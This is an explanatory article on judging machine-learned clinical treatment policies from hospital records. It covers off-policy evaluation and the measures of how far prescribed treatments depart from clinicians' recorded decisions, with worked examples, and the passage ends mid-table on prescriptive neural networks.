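# How far AI-prescribed treatments depart from clinicians' recorded decisions, and why it matters for safe use

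## How treatment rules are learned from records and judged without a trial

A treatment policy, or treatment rule, is a function that takes a patient's data and returns a treatment, or a probability for each available treatment. Clinical guidelines are simple policies. Researchers now also use machine learning to derive policies from hospital records. An algorithm searches thousands of past cases for the assignment of treatments to patients that it estimates would have given the best outcomes. The recorded treatment is the one the clinician gave, as logged in the data, and the prescribed treatment is the one the policy would give the same patient.

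Few of these policies reach a trial. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, reviewed medical uses of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, and found that most studies were retrospective. So when a paper reports that a policy would cut deaths, the figure is usually an estimate from old records. This is called off-policy evaluation, which means estimating how a new policy would perform using data produced under a different one.

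### Predicting risk and choosing treatment

For example, when a patient arrives at an emergency department with pneumonia, the doctor can admit them or send them home with antibiotics. A policy for this decision would use the patient's age, heart rate, blood tests and other data to return "admit" or "home".

Such a policy can be built from a risk model by admitting patients with a high predicted chance of dying and sending the rest home, but the predictions reflect the care that past patients received. A research project tried this in the mid-1990s, as *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes. One of the project's methods produced readable rules, including one that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of death than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually put asthmatics with pneumonia straight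 into intensive care, and the care worked so well that they died less often than the rest. Caruana and colleagues found the same pattern when they fitted a newer type of model to one of the project's datasets, which had 46 features for each of 14,199 patients.

"Asthma lowers risk" is a correct forecast of what happens under usual care, but using it as a reason to send asthmatics home could kill them. The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which nobody could interpret. The team did not use them on patients because it could not tell what other similar patterns they contained.

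A risk model predicts what will happen to a patient under usual hospital care. A policy needs a separate prediction for each treatment, including those that such patients seldom get. The review *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases* makes the same distinction in neurology, noting that a high predicted risk does not establish that any particular therapy will help the patient.

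### What the records contain, and what they lack

*Multimodal Prescriptive Deep Learning* (Bertsimas, Everest and Stoumpou, 2025) uses the standard setup, in which each patient has features *x* (age, test results, history), a recorded treatment *t* and an outcome *y*, such as death or survival. The records don't contain the counterfactual outcome, which is the outcome the same patient would have had under the treatment not given. With two treatments, every patient has two potential outcomes, and *Machine learning methods for estimating personalized treatment effects* notes that only one of them is observable. Collecting more records doesn't solve this, because each new record also lacks the counterfactual outcome.

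A randomized trial assigns treatment by chance, so the two groups are alike on average and the outcomes in one can be used to estimate how the other would have fared under the same treatment. In hospital records, clinicians chose the treatments, so the groups may differ in ways that affect their outcomes. Using one patient's outcome to estimate another's therefore requires two assumptions, which *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (2026) states. First, among patients with the same features, the choice of treatment must be unrelated to how they would have fared under each option. Second, every kind of patient must have at least some minimum probability of receiving each treatment.

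Confounding breaks the first assumption. It is a distortion that arises when something not accounted for, such as how ill the patient looked, affected both the treatment and the outcome. Suppose doctors admit the pneumonia patients who look grey and exhausted, but do not record how they look. Admitted patients will then die more often than patients with the same charted features who went home, and an algorithm will rate going home as safer. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, point out that no statistical test can confirm that the data include every confounder; someone who knows the disease has to argue that they do. *Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026), on the choice of hepatitis C drugs for patients who also have HIV, warns that when the assumptions fail, a supposedly optimal rule may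 ignore contraindications and leave patients worse off than current practice does.

The second assumption, called support or overlap, is that similar patients in the records received the treatment in question often enough to learn from. Where support is thin, a policy runs into distribution shift, meaning that it chooses treatments in situations for which the records hold few or no examples. Gottesman and colleagues saw this when they trained a policy on intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The policy tended to prescribe minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores (a 0-to-24 scale of organ failure, higher being worse). Nearly all such patients in the data had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The algorithm had no such untreated patients to learn from, and it rated the untried option above the options with known bad results.

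Assumptions about treatments that rarely appear in the records can greatly change a policy's estimated survival rate. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) shows this in ICU-Sepsis, a widely used simulated environment built from real intensive-care records. The environment has 713 patient states and 25 treatments, but only 2,238 of the 17,825 combinations have enough logged cases to estimate what happens next, so the designers had to make up the rest. By default, a rare treatment behaves like the average of the common ones in the same state, and a policy that picks treatments at random achieves 78% survival, about the same as the clinicians. The software also offers a harsher rule, under which any rare treatment leads to death. Under that rule, the random policy's survival falls to 1%, and the clinicians' falls to 42% because they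 too sometimes gave rare treatments.

Alif and colleagues use the harsh rule only as a lower bound, and nobody believes it describes medicine accurately. But the records cannot show where the truth lies between the bounds. Among comparisons where at least one policy used rare treatments, only 6.6% had the same winner however the gaps were filled.

### Two estimates of what a policy is worth

The more obvious way to estimate a policy's value is to predict outcomes with a model. Bertsimas and colleagues describe the usual way to do this, called the direct method. For each treatment, researchers fit a model on the patients who received it, then use these models to predict every patient's outcome under every treatment. The policy's estimated value is the average predicted outcome under the treatments it prescribes.

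The result now depends on predictions for patients unlike those used to fit the model, and ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of those predictions. In *How to select predictive models for decision-making or causal inference*, Doutreligne and Varoquaux (2025) simulated a treatment that helps mainly patients in bad health, nearly all of whom receive it. A flexible model (a random forest) predicted outcomes better than a straight-line model but estimated the treatment's effect less accurately. The data included hardly any untreated patients in bad health, and the straight-line model happened to extrapolate better to them. In wider tests on simulations and three health datasets, choosing a model by its plain prediction error was the worst of the selection methods compared.

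The doubly robust estimate adds a correction from real outcomes. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, brought it to the evaluation of policies, with web advertising and health care as their examples. For patient *i* and treatment *t*, in the form that Bertsimas and colleagues use, the estimated outcome is

estimate(*i*, *t*) = predicted(*i*, *t*) + [1 if *i* received *t*, otherwise 0] × (actual(*i*) − predicted(*i*, *t*)) / probability(*i* receives *t*)

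The probability in the last term comes from the clinicians' policy, which gives the probability that clinicians chose each treatment for a given kind of patient. The technical literature calls this the behaviour policy.

Small numbers make the working visible. Suppose that ten pneumonia patients look alike on paper. Their doctors admitted eight and sent two home, so the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. One of the eight died, and both patients at home survived. A model fitted beforehand predicts a 10% risk of death with admission and 6% at home. With death counted as 1 and survival as 0, the estimates are these:

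| Recorded treatment and outcome | Patients | Estimate for "admit" | Estimate for "home" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted, survived | 7 | 0.10 + (0 − 0.10)/0.8 = −0.025 | 0.06 + 0 = 0.06 |
| Admitted, died | 1 | 0.10 + (1 − 0.10)/0.8 = 1.225 | 0.06 + 0 = 0.06 |
| Home, survived | 2 | 0.10 + 0 = 0.10 | 0.06 + (0 − 0.06)/0.2 = −0.24 |

For all eight admitted patients, including the one who died, the estimate for "home" is 0.06. This is the model's prediction without any correction, because the correction is zero for a treatment the patient did not receive. If a policy would send these eight home, they are switched patients, and their estimated outcomes under the new treatment are model predictions alone.

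Single entries in such a table can be negative or exceed one and have no natural meaning as risks, but their average does. The "home" column averages exactly 0, which is the death rate of the two patients who really went home. The correction for all ten patients comes from these two, each with a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. If one of them had died, that patient's entry would have been 4.76, and the estimated mortality of "send everyone home", which is the column average, would have risen from 0 to 0.50. If no similar patient had gone home, there would be no correction in the column, and the estimate would be the model's 6%, whether or not that was accurate.

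Dudík and colleagues showed that the bias of the direct method is the average error of the outcome model, while the bias of the doubly robust estimate is the average *product* of that error and the relative error in the probabilities. The doubly robust estimate is therefore unbiased if either the outcome model or the probabilities are right (hence "doubly"). If the outcome model is off by 0.05 and the probabilities by a fifth, the bias is about 0.01. The correction adds variance, part of which grows with (1 − *p*)/*p*, where *p* is the probability that clinicians would have given the prescribed treatment. That factor is 1 when half of similar patients received the treatment and 19 when one in twenty did, so the correction becomes noisier as a policy moves further from what clinicians usually do. The correction does not protect against confounding, because the predictions and the probabilities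 both come from the same incomplete features.

The usual way to report an improvement can weaken the correction further. Bertsimas and colleagues compute the estimated gain from replacing recorded treatments with prescribed ones by comparing the table's entries for the two treatments for each patient. If the policy does not switch a patient's treatment, the two entries are the same and cancel. The estimated gain therefore comes entirely from switched patients, whose entries for the prescribed treatment are uncorrected predictions. In the example, a policy of sending everyone home would prevent an estimated 0.57 deaths among the ten patients. If one of the two patients at home had died, the estimate would still be 0.57 unless someone refitted the model, even though those two patients are the only direct evidence on the effect of going home. (The percentage gain would change, because the baseline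 would include the death.) This is the clearest reason for measuring how far a policy departs from recorded practice, whether one only counts switches or also measures their size.

Importance sampling does not need an outcome model. It keeps the patients whose care matched the policy and reweights them to represent everyone. In the example, each of the two patients at home counts five times. When treatment is a series of decisions, the method divides the policy's probability of each recorded choice by the clinicians' probability of it, then multiplies these ratios to get the patient's weight. If the policy names a single treatment at every step, one mismatch sets a patient's weight to zero. The effective sample size, meaning the number of patients who in practice contribute to the estimate, can then be a small fraction of the cohort. The clinicians' probabilities are also estimates. Raghu,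 Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, found that in a toy navigation task of 15 steps, an average error of 0.06 in these probabilities could make the estimated value wrong by more than 50%. On real sepsis records, their neural network's error in estimating clinicians' choices was about twice as large for the sickest patients as for the least sick.

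Because the methods have such different weaknesses, they can contradict each other. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) compared policies on 500 held-out sepsis patients and found that random treatment had a positive value by a direct estimate but a negative one by a doubly robust estimate. Effective sample size was low for every policy that departed from the estimated clinicians' policy. Zhao wants authors to publish such disagreement as a result in its own right, and adds that even when the methods agree, the assumptions they share still need to be checked.

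### Why a policy has to depart from practice at all

A policy can improve on recorded practice only by treating some patients differently, so closeness to that practice is not a virtue in itself. If a policy prescribed what the clinician gave to every patient, the estimate of its outcomes would be fully trustworthy, but those outcomes would be no better than the clinicians' own.

Recorded practice also probably leaves room for improvement, because it varies in ways that patients' needs do not explain. *Hospital variation in the treatment of cT1a renal cancer* (Bresser, van der Nat and colleagues, 2026) followed 544 small kidney tumours at seven Dutch teaching hospitals. The share that doctors treated actively, instead of watching them, ranged from 44% at one hospital to 85% at another. The hospital still mattered after adjustment for other illnesses, kidney function and the complexity of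 the tumour, though it accounted for only about 8% of the total variation in decisions. With treatment rates this different, the seven hospitals are unlikely all to be treating the same kind of tumour in the best way. *The Hidden Influences* also describes unexplained variation among primary care physicians as substantial and stable over years.

Settled practice can also be wrong. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, 2019) reviewed 3,017 reports of randomized trials and found 396 "medical reversals", in which an established practice proved no better than an earlier or lesser standard of care. That is 13% of all the trials, but about 24% of the 1,644 that tested an established practice. The true rate across medicine is probably lower, because researchers tend to run trials on practices they already doubt. Even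 so, an algorithm that treated clinicians' choices as the right answers would have learned many mistakes.

Variation in clinicians' decisions is useful because it provides the support needed to compare treatments. If one hospital operates and another watches and waits, the records contain both outcomes for similar patients, and an algorithm can compare them. When an algorithm prescribes something other than the treatment in a patient's record, that departure is well supported if clinicians gave the prescribed treatment to many similar patients, and poorly supported if they gave it to almost none. A simple count of departures does not distinguish between the two. Gottesman and colleagues therefore advise researchers to look for the best decisions among those clinicians did make, because "we cannot evaluate things that we have not tried".

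That advice has a drawback when nearly all clinicians follow the same mistaken practice. The records then hold few patients who were treated differently, so a policy that prescribed the better alternative would look unsupported. Researchers found the 396 reversals by running trials.

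## Ways to measure the distance between prescribed and recorded treatment

Suppose a hospital has records of ten patients with an injured spleen. The doctors observed four of them, blocked the bleeding vessel through a catheter in three (angioembolization), and removed the spleen in the other three (splenectomy). Number these options 0, 1 and 2, from least to most invasive. Three invented rules would treat the same patients like this:

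| Patient | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rule A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rule B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rule C | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The choice of measure determines which of three treatment rules is furthest from recorded care. Rule A prescribes embolization for every patient whom the doctors only observed. Rule B prescribes spleen removal for two of those patients. Rule C prescribes spleen removal for one observed patient and observation for one patient who had surgery.

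### Counting switches

The switch rate is the share of patients whose prescribed treatment differs from the recorded one. With *n* patients,

switch rate = (1/*n*) × sum over patients of [1 if prescribed(*i*) ≠ recorded(*i*), otherwise 0]

Agreement is one minus the switch rate. Rule A switches 40% of the patients, and rules B and C switch 20% each. The treatments don't have to be numbered, so the measure works for any set of options, and a hospital can use it to see how many decisions would change. But it counts a switch from observation to a catheter procedure the same as a switch from observation to surgery.

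When treatment is a series of decisions, researchers usually count decisions instead of patients. In *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data*, Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026) studied 78 children on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. For each hour, they inferred from the data whether clinicians had raised, lowered or left unchanged each of four settings, such as blood flow. A policy trained only to maximise the estimated outcome disagreed with the clinicians 68% of the time, compared with 6% for one trained to imitate them and 20% for a compromise between the two.

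The same paper folds disagreement into a "Performance-Safety Balance Score":

score = 2*VA* / (*V* + *A*)

Here *V* is the policy's estimated value, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and *A* is its closeness to the clinicians, which is (highest disagreement − own disagreement) / (highest disagreement − lowest disagreement). The compromise policy scores 0.65, against 0.50 for imitation and 0.47 for the policy trained only on outcomes. The highest and lowest values come from the policies under comparison, so adding one that departs much further from the clinicians would raise the closeness of most of the others, even though their prescriptions stayed the same. The "safety" in the name refers only to agreement with past clinicians, which Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues warn does not establish safety.

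High agreement is easy to get when clinicians nearly always do the same thing. Suppose they leave a setting alone in 95 hours out of 100. A policy that never changes it agrees with them 95% of the time but misses all five adjustments. For this reason, *Imitation learning for clinical decision support in pediatric ECMO* (Golivand Darvishvand, Skinner and colleagues, 2026) reports balanced accuracy, which is the agreement rate calculated separately for each recorded option and then averaged. If the five adjustments include both increases and decreases, the policy scores 100% on hours with no change, 0% on increases and 0% on decreases, for an average of 33%. A 6% disagreement rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the clinicians changed anything.

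Researchers also choose which decisions to count. *medR* (2026), a paper on designing rewards for clinical policies, reports the percentage of time steps on which the policy matches the clinician among patients who survived, on the reasoning that these are the successful examples. But survivors are on average less ill, and many would have lived under other treatments, so high agreement among them may mainly show that a policy copies the care of milder cases.

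Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, compared two policies for dosing fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) in sepsis. One came from a standard algorithm and the other from the same algorithm with a penalty for choices unlike those in the data. The standard policy agreed with clinicians more often over all time steps (68.7% against 64.2%), but less often over the last few steps of each stay (75.0% against 86.4%). Wanjari puts more weight on the late steps because there are many ways to keep a stable patient stable, whereas the final decisions come just before discharge or during a crisis. That seems fair for patients who went home. For those who died, late agreement means the policy would have chosen the same treatments that clinicians gave just before death, and it's hard to say whether that is a good sign.

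### Giving the gap a size

If the treatments have numbers, one can average the size of the gaps:

mean absolute difference = (1/*n*) × sum over patients of |prescribed(*i*) − recorded(*i*)|

Bertsimas and colleagues use this formula to check whether prescriptions are realistic. In the spleen example it gives 0.4 for all three rules, because rule A has four gaps of one step, while rules B and C each have two gaps of two steps. The mean absolute difference always equals the switch rate multiplied by the average gap among switched patients (0.4 × 1 for rule A, 0.2 × 2 for the others), so readers can't tell many small changes from a few drastic ones unless a paper also reports the switch rate.

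When there are only two options, numbered 0 and 1, the mean absolute difference equals the switch rate, the share of cases in which the prescribed and recorded treatments differ. This is true whether or not the options have a natural order. With three or more options, the order matters. If three antibiotics are numbered alphabetically, a change from the first to the third counts twice as much as a change from the first to the second, though the numbering has no clinical meaning. Unordered options like these can be the same or different, but there is no meaningful distance between them.

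Numbering can also go wrong when an order exists. If splenectomy were 1 and angioembolization 2, rule A would have a mean absolute difference of 0.8 and rules B and C would drop to 0.2, so that the two rules with the most drastic changes would look the most cautious. (Bertsimas and colleagues label the spleen treatments this way in their decision-tree diagrams, though they write that they ordered treatments by severity when they measured distance.)

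### What a severity scale can support

Putting the options in order gives an ordinal scale. Such a scale can show that splenectomy is more invasive than embolization, and embolization more invasive than observation, but not whether the two steps are equal. Amigó, Mizzaro and colleagues (2020), in *An Effectiveness Metric for Ordinal Classification*, take this view from Stevens's 1946 measurement theory. Any renumbering that keeps the order is as valid as the original, so a result that changes under renumbering depends on information the scale does not contain.

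The mean absolute difference fails this test. Losing a spleen is permanent, so a surgeon might reasonably think the step from embolization to splenectomy is three times as large as the step before it, which would make the numbers 0, 1 and 4. Another doctor might think the big step is doing any procedure at all, and prefer 0, 3 and 4.

| Measure | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch rate | 40% | 20% | 20% |
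| Mean absolute difference, scale 0, 1, 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Mean absolute difference, scale 0, 1, 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Mean absolute difference, scale 0, 3, 4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

No patient's treatment changes between the last three rows. If the lower step has size *a* and the upper step size *b*, rule A scores 0.4*a* and the other two rules each score 0.2(*a* + *b*). Rule A is therefore closer to recorded care than the others when *a* is smaller than *b*, further away when *a* is larger, and tied with them when the steps are equal, as the original scale assumes.

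Agreement stays the same however the treatments are numbered, but it doesn't measure how far a mismatched prescription is from recorded care. Amigó and colleagues also require that a measure improve whenever an answer moves closer to the right one. For a patient whom the doctors observed, changing the prescription from splenectomy to embolization brings it closer to recorded care but leaves agreement unchanged. The mean absolute difference and weighted kappa (a chance-corrected form of agreement that gives partial credit for near misses) both meet this requirement, but they depend on an assumed spacing between treatments. Of the measures the paper compares, only the one it proposes meets both conditions.

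That measure takes the spacing from the data. Two options are far apart if many recorded cases lie between them. More exactly, the closeness of a prescribed option to the recorded one is

closeness = −log₂(share of recorded cases from one option to the other)

where the share includes all the cases at the recorded option and half of those at the prescribed option. (For an exact match it is half of the cases at that option.) Adding up the closeness over patients and dividing by the total for a perfect match gives a score with a maximum of 1. Rule A scores 0.77, rule B 0.84 and rule C 0.82, so rule A is now the furthest from recorded care, and no renumbering can alter that.

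This is a strange way to measure the distance between treatments, though, because how often doctors choose an operation is a poor guide to what it does to a patient. If doctors had removed more spleens, the score would place splenectomy closer to observation, although the operation would be just as invasive. Amigó and colleagues designed the measure for tasks such as grading opinions. In their peer-review example, "weak accept" and "weak reject" are far apart when nearly every review is lukewarm, and close together when reviewers usually take a clear side.

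Equal spacing is still a defensible starting point. *Classification of Ordinal Data* describes losses that grow with the gap between class numbers as the more natural choice for ordered classes "in the absence of better information". Medicine often has better information, such as complication rates, days in hospital or the judgement of the specialists who will use the policy, and any of these could set the size of the steps. Researchers can also check whether their conclusion holds under two or three spacings. Better still, they can publish a table that counts the patients for each combination of recorded and prescribed treatment, which would have nine cells in the spleen example. Readers can then apply their own step sizes.

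### Over-treatment and under-treatment

The absolute value in the formula removes the direction of each change. An unnecessary splenectomy and a missed one both count as two steps, though one costs a patient an organ and the other may leave a patient bleeding. The signed mean difference keeps the direction:

signed mean difference = (1/*n*) × sum over patients of (prescribed(*i*) − recorded(*i*))

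The signed mean is +0.4 for rules A and B, which both increase treatment. For rule C it is 0, because the added splenectomy cancels the omitted one. A signed mean near zero can therefore come from a policy that changes nothing or from one that makes large changes in both directions.

The simplest solution is to report the upward and downward parts separately. Rules A and B have 0.4 upward and none downward, and rule C has 0.2 of each. Adding the two parts gives the mean absolute difference, and subtracting the downward part from the upward part gives the signed mean. Anyone who thinks under-treatment is worse than over-treatment can weight the two parts differently. Both parts, like the mean absolute difference, depend on the spacing of the scale.

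Direction turned out to matter in work on sedation and pain relief by Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*. Using records of 47,144 intensive-care stays, they trained two policies to set hourly doses of four kinds of drug. One aimed only to reduce pain, the other to reduce both pain and deaths up to 30 days after discharge. Doses are real quantities, so the spacing problem mostly goes away, but each drug has its own range. Romero-Hernández and Camara therefore define agreement as

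agreement = 1 − average over drugs and hours of |prescribed dose − recorded dose| / highest recorded dose of that drug

Both policies scored high, partly because their training penalised departures from the clinicians' doses. Dividing the difference between doses by the highest recorded dose also raises the scores. If the highest recorded dose of a drug is 100 mg an hour and a patient received 10 mg, a policy that prescribed nothing and one that prescribed 20 mg would both score 0.90 for that hour. Hours in which the patient received none of the drug and the policy prescribed none count as perfect agreement.

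The signed differences distinguished the two policies. For patients with more accompanying illnesses, the pain-only policy tended to prescribe more opioid and less propofol, a sedative, than the clinicians gave. The policy that also included survival as a goal tended to do the reverse. Romero-Hernández and Camara had to examine each drug separately and relate the signed difference to how ill the patients were, because positive and negative differences could have cancelled out in a single average over all drugs and patients, as they do for rule C.

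### Two drugs at once

Sepsis policies usually choose a dose of fluid and a dose of vasopressor together. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, combine the two gaps as one would combine distances north and east on a map:

joint distance = √(fluid gap² + vasopressor gap²)

The joint distance between a policy's doses and the clinician's recorded doses is the square root of the sum of the squared gaps for each drug. If the policy is three levels away on fluids and four on vasopressors, the distance is 5, whereas adding the gaps would give 7. Squaring makes a change concentrated in one drug count as larger than the same total change spread over both. Two levels on one drug give a distance of 2, while one level on each gives about 1.4. The formula assumes this ordering, but whether it is right is a question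 for pharmacologists. Researchers compute the distance for every four-hour step, average it over each patient's stay, and then examine whether the average is related to how the patient fared.

Tan and colleagues measure the gaps in dose levels. They divide each drug's doses into five levels using quantiles, which are cut-offs set by the share of recorded doses below them. This puts fluids and vasopressors on a common scale despite their different units, but the scale only ranks doses. Because most patients get modest doses and a few get very large ones, the top level can cover a much wider range of doses than the levels below it, and one step up the scale can mean very different amounts of drug. Combining the two gaps into a joint distance also requires assuming that one level of fluid is equivalent to one level of vasopressor.

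Reporting each drug separately avoids that exchange rate. Wanjari reports average deviations of 0.496 for vasopressors and 0.02 for fluids under the standard policy, and 0.572 and 0.046 under the policy with the penalty. Both policies differed little from clinicians' decisions on fluids and much more on vasopressors, which one combined figure would have hidden.

### Policies that return probabilities

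Many policies return a probability for each treatment. Researchers often count only the most probable one when they compute agreement, so a policy that gives the clinician's choice a probability of 0.51 and one that gives it 0.99 get the same credit. The mean action probability uses the number itself:

mean action probability = (1/*n*) × sum over patients of policy(recorded(*i*))

where policy(*t*) is the probability that the policy gives to treatment *t* for that patient. If a policy always returns a single treatment, this is the same as agreement. Wanjari interprets the probability as a sign of how reasonable the clinician's choice was in the policy's terms. That reads a lot into it, because a policy can be confident and wrong, especially where it had few similar cases to learn from.

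All the measures so far compare a prescription with what one clinician did for one patient. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares it with what clinicians tend to do for patients of that kind. For each patient it is

KL = sum over treatments *t* of policy(*t*) × ln(policy(*t*) / clinicians(*t*))

where clinicians(*t*) comes from the clinicians' policy. It is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical, and researchers usually average it over patients.

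In the earlier example, doctors admitted eight of ten pneumonia patients who look alike on paper and sent two home. A policy of admitting everyone has a KL divergence of ln(1/0.8), or 0.22, and a policy of sending everyone home has a KL divergence of ln(1/0.2), or 1.61. If doctors had never sent such a patient home, the second figure would be infinite. In this form, the KL divergence is large when a policy prescribes treatments that clinicians rarely choose, so it measures support as well as distance. Switching to a treatment that 40% of similar patients received contributes 0.92, while switching to one that 1% received contributes 4.61.

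The KL divergence also changes if the policy and the clinicians swap places in the formula. The swapped version is infinite for the policy of admitting everyone, because doctors sometimes did not admit patients. A paper that reports a KL divergence should therefore give its direction, which Wanjari's definition does not. Both versions depend on how accurately the clinicians' policy is estimated. Neither version uses any order among the treatments, so a rare small change in dose counts the same as an equally rare drastic one.

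KL divergence and action probability can rank policies in opposite orders. A policy that admits each of the pneumonia patients with probability 0.8, as the doctors did, has a KL divergence of zero, the best possible. But its mean action probability is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, lower than the 0.80 of the policy that admits everyone. When doctors vary in how they treat similar patients, a policy that exactly reproduces their treatment rates will often differ from their individual decisions.

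Wanjari's results contain such a reversal. The standard policy was closer to the clinicians by agreement and by action probability (0.5741 against 0.5679), while the policy with the penalty was closer by KL divergence (0.0052 against 0.0057). The differences are too small for me to draw any conclusion about the two policies, but they show that the choice of measure can change which policy appears closer.

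### Rankings and overall shares

Rank correlation drops the sizes of the gaps altogether. Spearman's version ranks the patients by recorded treatment and again by prescribed treatment, with tied patients sharing the average rank, and computes the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks:

rank correlation = covariance of the two sets of ranks / product of their standard deviations

Rank correlation runs from −1 to 1 and doesn't change if the treatments are renumbered in the same order. For the spleen patients it is 0.85 for rule A, 0.46 for rule B and 0.43 for rule C. Rule A switches the most patients but has the highest correlation because patients who had more invasive treatments still get treatment at least as invasive as everyone else's. A policy that moves every patient up one step on a longer scale has a rank correlation of 1 even though it matches no recorded treatment, which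 is why Amigó and colleagues reject rank correlation for tasks where the category itself matters.

Rank correlation suits policies that rank patients for a single treatment. Arno and Demeester (2025), in *Annotation-Assisted Learning of Treatment Policies From Multimodal Electronic Health Records*, ranked intensive-care patients by how much they would benefit from antibiotics. The rank correlation with recorded antibiotic treatment was only 0.07. They also report the Jaccard overlap, the number of patients in both of two groups divided by the number in at least one. It was 0.034 for the top 5% of the ranking and 0.146 for the top half.

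Even a ranking that perfectly matched recorded practice would have an overlap of only 0.37, because its top half is compared with the 18.5% of patients who received antibiotics in the period studied. A random ranking would score about 0.16, so the learned ranking was about as close to recorded practice as chance would make it. Arno and Demeester point out that the recorded treatment is a yes or no, not a full ranking, and that they cannot tell which policy is best without knowing the true effects.

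A hospital manager may care less about individual patients than about totals. The change in overall shares is

share change = ½ × sum over treatments of |prescribed share − recorded share|

The share change is the smallest proportion of patients who would have to switch treatments to reach the new totals, so it can never exceed the switch rate. Rule A's share change is 40%, because it raises embolization from 30% of patients to 70% and ends observation. Rule B's is 20%. Rule C's is zero, because it still assigns four patients to observation, three to embolization and three to surgery. The share change helps in planning beds and operating rooms, and it can reveal a policy that sends nearly everyone to one treatment, but it cannot show that the right patients are getting each treatment.

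Bertsimas and colleagues add a cruder check, the percentage of available treatments that a policy prescribes to at least one patient. Rule A uses two of the three spleen treatments, or 67%, and the other rules use all three. A treatment prescribed once counts as much as one prescribed often, so a high percentage is weak evidence that prescriptions are spread evenly across treatments.

Comparing how often clinicians and a learned policy choose each treatment is more informative when researchers group patients by how ill they are. Tan and colleagues make this comparison for all 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor levels, separately for patients with SOFA scores below 8 and those with scores of 8 or more. Clinicians mostly chose low doses in both groups. The learned policy favoured minimal treatment for the less ill patients, and moderate fluids with selective use of vasopressors for the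 sicker ones.

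## Prescriptive neural networks tested on six datasets

In a January 2025 preprint, Bertsimas and colleagues introduced the prescriptive neural network and tested it alongside other methods on six datasets. They reported each method's estimated gain and its distance from recorded treatment. They consider a method good if it combines a high gain with a low distance, because a high gain alone might come from moving a disproportionate number of patients to other treatments.

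### How the network learns to prescribe

Before training starts, separate models estimate how each patient would fare under each treatment, in most of the datasets by the doubly robust method. The network then takes a patient's features and returns a probability for each treatment. Training adjusts the network to make this quantity as small as possible:

training loss = (1/*n*) × sum over patients and treatments of probability(*i*, *t*) × estimate(*i*, *t*)

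Here estimate(*i*, *t*) is the estimated bad outcome, such as death, for patient *i* under treatment *t*. Once trained, the network prescribes the treatment it assigns the highest probability.

The ten pneumonia patients in the earlier example have the same recorded characteristics, so the network would have to give them all the same prescription. Their estimates average 0.125 for "admit" and 0 for "home". Training would therefore push the probability of "home" towards 1 for all ten, though doctors had admitted eight of them. It would do the same even if the average for "home" were only 0.001 lower than for "admit", because the loss doesn't penalize departures from the recorded treatment.

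Two of the datasets include clinical notes. A language model called Clinical Longformer turns each patient's notes into 768 numbers, and a standard compression step reduces these to 32. The 32 numbers are then used as inputs alongside the ordinary data.

Neural networks are hard to interpret, so Bertsimas and colleagues also fit a decision tree to each network's prescriptions. This "mirrored" tree gives doctors readable rules that approximate what the network would prescribe.

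### Six datasets, 25 models each

Five of the datasets are medical. The sixth tests the method on shop prices.

| Dataset | Records | Options | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart valves | 2,127 patients, with notes | Two types of replacement valve | Fewer pacemakers |
| Liver injuries | 722 patients, with notes | Surgery or no surgery | Fewer deaths |
| Diabetes | 58,200 patients | Combinations of insulin, metformin and other oral drugs | Lower haemoglobin A1c, a measure of average blood sugar |
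| Spleen injuries | 35,954 patients | Observation, angioembolization or splenectomy | Fewer deaths |
| REBOA | 9,998 trauma patients | A balloon in the aorta to stop bleeding, or no balloon | Fewer deaths |
| Groceries | 97,295 transactions | Price of strawberries, from $2 to $5 | More revenue |

Bertsimas and colleagues used half of their data for training, rather than the usual 70% or 80%. This left enough patients in the test set to train the models that estimate outcomes under the treatments those patients did not receive. For each method and dataset, they trained five models on each of five random splits, or 25 models in total.

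Repeating the splits protects against a lucky division of the data, but not against confounding, which distorts both halves in the same way. A network that wrongly learned from one half to advise against surgery would still score well on the other.

### Gain against distance

On the four datasets without notes, Bertsimas and colleagues compared the network and its mirrored tree with three established methods. "Regress and compare" predicts the outcome under each treatment and picks the treatment with the best prediction. A causal forest averages many decision trees, each built to find groups of patients who respond differently to the treatments. An optimal policy tree is a single readable tree with the same training goal as the network. Each cell below gives the estimated gain on the test set, then the mean absolute difference.

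| Method | Diabetes | Spleen | REBOA | Groceries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regress and compare | +2.0%, 0.46 | +8.0%, 0.34 | −17.8%, 0.28 | +94.2%, 1.03 |
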